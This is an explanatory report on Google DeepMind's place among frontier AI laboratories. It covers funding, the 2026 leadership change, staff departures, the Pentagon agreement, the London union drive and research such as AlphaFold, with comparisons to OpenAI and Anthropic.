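# Google DeepMind's role in AI research and its competition with OpenAI and Anthropic

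## The three companies, what they build and who pays for it

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It builds Gemini, a family of AI models that answer questions, write software and handle images, sound and video. Google uses these models in its search engine, its cloud services and a chatbot app, also named Gemini. The laboratory's two main competitors are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. All three train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so people in the industry call them frontier laboratories. Their long-run aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, though each company defines it differently.

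Google DeepMind belongs to one of the most profitable companies in the world, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise money from outside investors. One of those investors is Google, which owns more than an eighth of Anthropic and rents it some of the chips that run Claude.

### How a frontier model is made, and why it costs so much

A chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. Engineers split an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feed it through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. So the laboratory trains it further on examples of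 good answers, and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well for software and mathematics because a computer can often check the result.

A simple formula gives the size of the first stage. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction, so the total is

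C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Meta published both numbers for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. One of the best chips of that time managed about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. A single chip would have needed some 3,000 years, and 16,000 of them would need about ten weeks.

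Laboratories pay for this because the returns are fairly predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models and fitted the average prediction error L with the formula

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here A and B are constants and E is the error that no model can remove. Bigger models and more text always reduce the error, but because the exponents are small, each further reduction takes much more of both. Halving both removable terms takes about eight times the parameters and twelve times the text, or roughly ninety times the computation. Better methods have since greatly reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, and laboratories have mostly used the savings to build more capable models.

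The first training run is only part of the cost. Companies also use chip time to answer customers, to run many experiments that lead nowhere, and for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes huge numbers of attempts. The industry calls this chip time compute and often measures the supply in gigawatts of electric power that the data centres draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

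### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own research group in California, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis ran the laboratory until August 2026, when he became its chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over day-to-day control. Investors can buy shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, but not in the laboratory itself. The laboratory's main models are the Gemini family, which reached its fourth generation in 2026 and includes smaller, cheaper Flash models. It also gives away Gemma, a family of models that others can run on their own machines.

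Advertising and cloud computing pay for this. Alphabet took in $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 25 percent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Search and related advertising brought in about half of that. Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies, doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion and tripled its operating profit to $11.1 billion.

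Even so, Alphabet's profits no longer pay for all of it. Capital spending, the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, hit a record $51.4 billion in that quarter. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts free cash flow, the cash left from operations after such spending, at minus $9.1 billion. Rijo (2026) calculated from the accounts, in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, that Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (a form of debt) in the same period. Alphabet plans to spend up to $205 billion in 2026, Fortune reported in October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. On Rijo's figures, that left $63 billion to $73 billion for the last three months of the year.

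These sums cover data centres for search, YouTube and cloud customers, including some of Google DeepMind's competitors, so none of them is the laboratory's budget. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

Alphabet's ownership gives Google DeepMind some room to fall behind. In a note to staff in August 2026, which Google published with one from Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, Hassabis called Google "the only company that has the full stack", meaning chips, data centres, models and the products that use them (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Hassabis had good reason to promote the company, but an outsider made much the same point. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan (2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines,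 and staff burnout led to the unraveling*) that winning on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do very well without having the best one. When he said this, Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of several rivals on his index.

### OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Donations could not cover the cost of compute, so in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. Microsoft became the largest of those investors. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, turned the laboratory into a consumer business almost by accident. In October 2025 OpenAI converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The original nonprofit,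 now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and about 26 percent of the shares, while Microsoft received about 27 percent. Later fundraising has diluted both stakes.

OpenAI's models are called GPT. The newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, came out in November 2026. OpenAI sells them through ChatGPT subscriptions and the coding tool Codex, and to companies that build them into their own products. It has also begun to sell advertising.

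Private investors have covered the gap between sales and costs. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (youraireference.pages.dev, 2026). It filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) on June 8, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). It then returned to private investors, who by September were offering to value it at $1.2 trillion while OpenAI held out for $1.5 trillion, according to several reports compiled by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. OpenAI has since lowered its target to $1.25 trillion. It has indicated that it will probably list in 2027, according to a CNBC report cited in Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

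OpenAI's weak point in late 2026 was growth. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20 percent less than it had hoped. The Journal's unnamed sources blamed a disappointing reception for GPT-6.2. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also reports this explanation. OpenAI responded that its advertising business is growing fast and that it sees new opportunities in cybersecurity.

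OpenAI's annualized figure of $50 billion is a forecast based on recent business. The company takes the money from active subscriptions in a recent period and adds a year's usage fees, projected from recent usage. Actual revenue in the third quarter was about $10 billion, which would make $40 billion over a year. Both figures can be right, since sales grew by half between the second quarter and the third, but the $50 billion is not comparable to another company's audited sales.

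### Anthropic

A group of former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021, with a stated focus on AI safety. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group and are now the company's chief executive and president. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and much of its growth in 2026 came from Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. Its most capable models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic also offers cheaper models called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

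Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document American companies file before an IPO, describes an unusual division of power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon hold mostly Class N shares, which earn the same returns as ordinary shares but have almost no voting power.

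Anthropic's sales have grown unusually fast. Revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone it was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). As sales grew, compute spending fell relative to revenue. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55 percent of its revenue a year later, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), a newsletter article that works from the S-1 and credits a bot as co-author.

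Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported that the same filing shows a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traces the loss to a revaluation of debt rather than to spending. Anthropic had borrowed from partners through notes that convert into its shares, and as the shares became more valuable, it had to record a larger debt. Mowshowitz puts cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion. By his reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in its lifetime and still held $131 billion.

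Anthropic then raised nearly as much again when it went public. It sold shares at $83 each, began trading on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT on November 19, and closed the offering the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The public sale raised $93.5 billion, and a private sale to seven technology companies raised another $26 billion. The IPO was the largest on record, ahead of SpaceX's in June, and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

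*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and that $70.7 billion of this falls due within twelve months of the end of September 2026. Some of its suppliers extend it credit. Broadcom, which helps Google develop its chips, leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes at 9 percent interest instead of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

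### Google as Anthropic's shareholder and supplier

Google began investing in Anthropic in early 2023, with about $300 million. It promised up to $2 billion more that October and added another $1 billion in early 2025. According to court documents that became public that year, Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seat.

The sums became much larger in 2026. Under a March agreement, Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion in further financing through 2030. Anthropic's access to that financing depends partly on meeting revenue targets, which the companies redacted in the published contract. Google bought another $10 billion of shares at the IPO, which counted toward the $20 billion and left $10 billion available. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, puts Google's stake after the sale at 13.4 percent,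 just behind Amazon's 14.6 percent and below a 14.99 percent cap that Google can waive. That stake is worth around $200 billion at the IPO valuation.

Google also supplies Anthropic with chips. It designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), trains Gemini on it and rents it out through Google Cloud. In October 2025 Anthropic announced it would use up to a million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Anthropic made a further agreement with Google and Broadcom in April 2026. inter.capital, an investment firm's site, describes it as about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs between 2027 and 2031, while Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives five gigawatts. The figures may cover different contracts.

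Anthropic's filings contain firmer dollar figures. The company must spend a minimum amount with Google Cloud through July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That minimum was about $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion in an amended version, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Separately, Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity that Google and other providers will deliver between 2028 and 2031.

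Google gains in several ways when Anthropic grows. Its stake in Anthropic rises in value. The shares it bought for $10 billion at the IPO were worth about $13 billion on December 1, when Anthropic traded above $110. Google also collects rent on chips and data centres, and Anthropic pays it a fee on sales of Claude to Google Cloud customers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, calculates that Anthropic pays such fees on nearly half of its revenue across all the cloud companies. TPU orders on this scale also help Google spread the cost of designing a chip that its own laboratory needs.

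A common worry about such arrangements is that an investor is paying a customer to buy its own products. The worry has some basis here, but Google's two investments in Anthropic in 2026 come to about $20 billion, a sixth of the minimum that Anthropic owes Google Cloud. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors. The bigger danger for Google is probably that Anthropic stops growing and can't pay what it owes. Alphabet's shareholders would have trouble judging that danger from Alphabet's own reports. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings for the year and found four partners whose ties to Anthropic both sides name, but Google was not among them.

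The arrangement also has drawbacks for Google. Renting chips to Anthropic leaves fewer for Google DeepMind until Google builds more. Google gains when a business switches from GPT to Claude, but when one switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses the full sale and receives only rent and a fee. No public figures show how many of Anthropic's customers have made each switch. Google's stake also gives it little say over Anthropic. Google can defer some financing if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, though Zinner notes that nothing in the documents shows a supplier using such rights to apply pressure.

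### Where the three stood in December 2026

The third quarter of 2026 is the latest with figures for all three companies. Alphabet's figures come from Xinhua, OpenAI's loss from Landymore, and the rest from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic's loss is an estimate based on the EconoTimes statement that OpenAI's loss was 24 times as large, and the two companies' accounting differs.

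| | Alphabet (whole company) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $127.6 billion | about $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $40.6 billion profit | $13.5 billion loss | about $0.6 billion loss |
| Stock market | listed | confidential filing, listing likely in 2027 | listed since November 19 |
| Main strength | own chips, cloud and products | consumer chatbot | sales to businesses |

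By early December Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue and valuation, and it received 55 percent of business spending on access to language models, nearly twice OpenAI's share. OpenAI still led among consumers but was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. Google's Gemini app had a billion users, and the company had a new generation of models after a summer of missed deadlines. Google could also draw on an operating profit larger than its two rivals' combined revenue.

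## How Google DeepMind is controlled inside Alphabet

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright and can overrule its leaders on anything. For about nine years it mostly let them choose their own research. That changed when language models became central to Google's business, and by August 2026 a Google senior vice president in California was running the laboratory. Cai's Reuters report *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, which draws on seven people who know the Gemini project, treats this as the latest stage in a loss of autonomy that began when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind also gained a great deal from Google over that period. It now builds Google's main AI models and some of the products that use them, which is a large part of why Google wants tighter control.

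### The purchase and the failed bid for autonomy

Google paid around $650 million for DeepMind in 2014, according to Cai. The founders wanted more than money, and Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to guard against abuse of the technology. DeepMind's founders later said that Google had also promised not to put their work to military use. Hassabis stayed in charge in London, and DeepMind in effect chose its own research problems with Google's funding.

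The ethics board was a weak check. DeepMind wouldn't say who sat on it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had ever changed a decision. Among DeepMind's leaders, Suleyman had pressed Google hardest for such a board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for something like a separate legal entity. Such an entity has its own directors, who owe duties to it and can refuse the parent's requests, whereas a board that only gives advice depends on the owner's goodwill. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) names two of the managers' proposals, a partial spin-out from Google and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the managers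 thought their research too sensitive for the existing arrangement.

Google called off the talks in April 2021. By Singh's account, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work, so Google would largely be reviewing itself. Google had little reason to offer DeepMind more independence, because it had covered the laboratory's losses for years and would have lost control of the research just as it was becoming useful.

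### The merger with Google Brain

Throughout this time Google had a second AI group, Google Brain, which Google engineer Jeff Dean co-founded in 2011 and led in the United States, separately from Hassabis's laboratory. Google accepted having two groups while AI was mostly research. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. About five months later Hassabis told Mallaby that this was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn".

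Pichai merged the two groups on April 20, 2023. In a note to staff, Hassabis said the merger was meant to increase speed, simplify decisions and combine the researchers with Google's computing power (Google DeepMind, 2023). Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, more critically described it as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind.

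Hassabis gained authority on paper. In his memo, *Google DeepMind*, Pichai named him chief executive of the combined unit and put him in charge of developing Google's most capable general AI systems. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai and serving both the new unit and Google Research, the company's broader research division. Google also set up a scientific board to oversee the unit's research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023).

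But the merger also ended any realistic prospect of a legal separation. The unit now employed Google's own researchers and was building Gemini, the model that Google's products would depend on. Hassabis doesn't seem to have wanted to manage Gemini closely. Two of Cai's sources said he handed it to his deputies soon after getting it started in 2023.

### Products move in, and a deputy gets his own line to Pichai

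A year after the merger, Pichai moved the remaining model-building teams out of Google Research and into DeepMind. In his April 2024 memo, *Building for our AI future*, he wrote that this would concentrate the most compute-intensive work in one place and give Google's product divisions a single point of access to models. Google Research kept quantum computing and other computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science.

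The same memo moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams, which check models for harm, to DeepMind so that they would be closer to the engineers who build the models. Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Google's central Trust and Safety group, where Pichai was putting more money into testing. After these changes, DeepMind controlled more of model development than before, but teams elsewhere in Google did some of the checking.

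In October 2024 Google moved the team behind the Gemini app into DeepMind too. Until then, the laboratory had handed its models to a product team elsewhere in the company. The move put the people who trained the model and the people who ran the app under the same boss, which let users' complaints inform the next round of training sooner. It also made the research laboratory responsible for a consumer product and its deadlines.

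In June 2025 Pichai gave DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the additional post of chief AI architect for all of Google. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported from a company memo that he would answer directly to Pichai in the new role, still answer to Hassabis in his old one, and move from London to California. Pichai wanted Gemini in Google's products faster, and Reuters noted that Alphabet was under pressure to show a return on its AI spending.

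This was probably the decisive step for Gemini. Kavukcuoglu, one of Hassabis's deputies, now had his own line to Google's chief executive, a desk at headquarters and a mandate that covered every Google product. Five of Cai's sources said he had taken over model development more than a year before August 2026. Four said some of DeepMind's other leaders lost influence in the months after his promotion.

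Kavukcuoglu also had the backing of Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, according to one of those sources. Brin holds no executive title, but he and his co-founder Larry Page have long held about half the votes in Alphabet. At a town hall in April 2026, Brin urged hundreds of DeepMind staff to move faster. Cai also reports that he has steered resources towards projects he favours, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Kavukcuoglu leads Gemini from a desk beside Brin's, according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside*, a summary of a Financial Times report.

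### The change of August 5, 2026

On August 5, 2026, Pichai announced that Hassabis would stop running the laboratory. Hassabis became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai. He took charge of Gemini development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve software developers. Nobody took the title of chief executive, but a Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions.

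Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as Hassabis's own wish. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted time for the big picture. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role, and that Hassabis was already spending much of his time on engagements outside the company. Both said Hassabis would keep advising the lab. A chair usually heads a company's board, which can dismiss the chief executive, but the memos give Hassabis no comparable power over Kavukcuoglu or Gemini.

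Hassabis also wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while", which fits what Cai's sources said about who was already in charge of them. Losing a founder at the top who could resist Google internally mattered more for DeepMind's autonomy. A 2025 Reuters investigation, which Cai cites, found that Hassabis had worked against some projects that might have brought Alphabet revenue or helped it in the AI race. His allies at Google denied that he had neglected the business.

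Senior executives at Google Cloud welcomed the appointment, a source told Reuters in a story carried by Cyprus Mail (2026). Cai reports that they expected it to ease their arguments with DeepMind over TPUs. Google doesn't have enough of these chips for both Gemini and its cloud customers. Whoever decides how to divide them has a strong influence over what DeepMind can research, regardless of who reports to whom.

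Google didn't link the change to its delayed flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, though Pichai's memo mentioned "areas where we need to improve". But the Financial Times reported that executives had become frustrated with Hassabis. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* quotes a post by Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every and thought the disagreement was about research. He wrote that Google had to catch up on coding, while Hassabis cared more about other directions, such as world models (systems that learn to simulate an environment). These explanations are compatible. Hassabis, who had already stepped back from Gemini, and Pichai, who wanted faster results, could both have been content with the arrangement.

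Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes a memo in which Kavukcuoglu's main concern was the "clearest possible path" to delivering the planned Gemini models. He called for "absolute intention and velocity".

Jeff Dean's departure became public the same day. After 27 years at Google, he was leaving to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) lists the colleagues who joined him: Sanjay Ghemawat, his long-time partner on Google's computing systems; Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with Dean; and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply cloud computing. Dean told The New York Times that outside a public company the team could make decisions that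 weren't purely in its financial interest.

Google said the two moves were unconnected, but both weakened DeepMind's independence. Three of Cai's sources said that staff under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google didn't immediately tell those staff what would happen to their teams. At an August 6 meeting of the whole unit, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that daily work would stay the same but that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure.

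By December the unit was releasing products rapidly. 凤凰网科技's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), whose title begins "From research laboratory to AI product factory", covers several weeks of releases that a DeepMind employee had listed online. They include two Gemini 4 models, a hosting service for AI agents, speech tools, a video editor and a generator of interactive virtual worlds. Much of this work must have begun before the new management took over, because large models take many months to build and Hassabis had already mentioned progress on Gemini 4 in his farewell memo.

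### The engineers' account and Google's denials

The August announcement shocked staff in London, and most of the unit learned of it only when it became public. Nolan spoke to three current employees and one former employee for Fortune, and asked Google about their complaints.

| Subject | The employees | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Without its own chief executive, the laboratory loses some of its separation from Alphabet | DeepMind keeps separate leadership and research autonomy |
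| Location | Power is moving to headquarters in Mountain View, California | It is not; Hassabis and much of the leadership stay in London |
| Coding | Google failed to make it a priority in the summer of 2025 | The company needs to improve, and its teams are working on it |
| Workload | 60-hour weeks, constant crunch time and burnout | The field is intensely competitive, and some researchers have publicly said they are excited about their work |
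| Hassabis | Rarely seen around the Gemini teams | Often in the London office, with regular visits to Mountain View |

Google's own announcements support what the four anonymous sources say about control, although four people can't speak for a laboratory of thousands and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Google's answer about London is mostly about where people work. The person with the final say works in Mountain View and reports to Google's chief executive, which is compatible with having a large London office with some freedom in its research. One of the engineers called the August change a "small step" in a longer trend, which seems about right given how much had moved before.

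Google hardly disputes the complaint about coding, but whether the reorganisation will help depends on the cause. One of Nolan's engineers said that Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. If so, the parent company's commercial worries contributed to the problem, and bringing the laboratory closer to the parent is a questionable remedy. Two of Cai's sources instead blamed a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which left too little capacity for coding. Giving one person the final say could plausibly resolve the disagreements. All three explanations may be partly true, and nothing public shows how much each contributed.

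### The researchers who left

Two of the best-known departures came in the same week of June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, went to OpenAI. He had co-invented the transformer, the design behind almost all language models, and Google had rehired him in 2024 through a deal with his start-up, Character.AI, that reportedly cost $2.7 billion. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold, also left for Anthropic. Dean and Vinyals left in August, so Gemini lost three of its technical leaders in about two months.

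The employees who spoke to Nolan attributed departures to generous offers from rivals, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich from shares in a company about to go public. One engineer said Google responded with large retention bonuses for some staff. A spokesperson called movement between technology companies normal. It's hard to say how unusual Google's losses were without a count of departures at all three laboratories. Anthropic's listing in November has since removed part of the financial attraction of joining it, though OpenAI remains unlisted.

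Google would still share in the success of some of these people through its stakes in Anthropic and Discovery Loop, but it can no longer decide what Jumper and Dean work on.

### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the US Department of Defense run Gemini on its classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Over 580 people at Google, including some senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider, as Nolan reported. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Although DeepMind had built the model, Google decided who could use it, and Pichai had the power to reverse that decision.

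Employees had won a similar fight in 2018, when some 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* recounts that Google did not renew the contract. Google also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025, so staff in 2026 had no published company rule against weapons work to appeal to. In an April 2024 memo, Pichai had also warned employees not to use work to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

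WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals* quotes Google's defence that it remained committed to a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". The dispute is over who decides what counts as appropriate. A contract that allows any lawful use leaves the customer a lot of discretion unless it gives Google a way to object.

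Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June over the agreement. He said that months of argument inside the company, including an attempt to win Dean's support, had achieved nothing. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Google might have faced similar penalties if it had refused.

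### The London union drive

Some of DeepMind's London staff decided that letters were not enough, and on May 5, 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said the staff wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Their other demands included the return of the weapons pledge and an independent ethics body, which DeepMind's founders had sought in 2014.

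The Next Web reported that DeepMind's UK workers had voted 98 percent in favour of a union. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Workers in UK Launch Union Bid Over Military AI Deals* reports that the vote was held within the CWU, and Fortune (2026) reported that there had been no vote among DeepMind's employees in general. The figure therefore measures support among people who had already joined a union, and provides very little information about their colleagues' views.

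On May 20, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The two sides then disagreed about which employees a union would represent. On November 12, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot. A CWU official said management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Separately, a new law has given unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google will let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

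At the start of December, the organisers expected a vote soon. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would represent 1,200 employees, compared with roughly 1,000 in earlier reports, and that a simple majority of those voting would decide the ballot. Two organisers told Steinhorn that they want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that lets armies automate killing. Winning the ballot wouldn't secure that right, because British law only requires an employer to bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to agree to negotiate over anything else, including the Pentagon contract.

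## What Google DeepMind researches and what it publishes

Google DeepMind builds both general models, such as Gemini, and scientific systems that each use one kind of data for one task, such as predicting a protein's shape or a hurricane's path. Gemini contributes far more to Google's revenue, but the scientific systems made the laboratory famous and attracted many of its researchers.

For most of its history, DeepMind chose hard problems with clear tests of success and gave each a dedicated team, an approach that produced AlphaFold. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the AI for Science team, told the Financial Times that this had been the strategy for nine years and that it "has evolved". The lab now also builds research assistants on top of Gemini, an approach that produced the mathematical agents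 of 2026, and hopes these assistants will eventually automate parts of scientific work.

### AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence in minutes or hours.

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, first searches databases for sequences from other species that are similar to the protein's own. When two positions in a chain touch, a mutation at one often comes with a compensating mutation at the other, so positions that change together across species are probably close together in the folded protein. A neural network passes information back and forth between a table of these related sequences and a second table, which holds its current estimate of how each pair of positions relates.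 A final stage turns the result into coordinates for the atoms, with a confidence score for each position. DeepMind trained the network on structures that laboratories had already determined.

The main test was CASP, a contest in which entrants predict the structures of proteins from their sequences. Experimenters have already found the structures but not yet released them, so entrants can't tune their programs to the answers. AlphaFold 2's median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers treat 90 as roughly comparable with experiment. CASP co-founder John Moult said at the time that the program had "largely solved" structure prediction, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

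DeepMind then put more than 200 million predicted protein structures in a free database. In 2024 it released AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. Moult still sees several unsolved problems. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and researchers struggle to predict those shapes or how molecules will bind to them.

By July 2026 Google had dissolved the dedicated team, and a spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves were more than a year old. Outside scientists took this calmly, since independent groups had already built their own versions. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?"

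The commercial side of this work went to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Alphabet split off from DeepMind in 2021. It has partnerships with Novartis and Eli Lilly. In May 2026 it raised $2.1 billion, bringing its outside funding to about $2.7 billion, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Isomorphic wrote in a February technical report that its IsoDDE system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest pairings of proteins and drug-like molecules.

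Predicting how a molecule binds is an early step in making a drug. Most candidates fail later, because they are unsafe or don't help patients. In October Isomorphic was still preparing its first application for a human trial and planned to submit it by the end of the year.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by trial and selection. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a simple program that solves it badly. The user also supplies an evaluator, a second program that scores any proposed solution.

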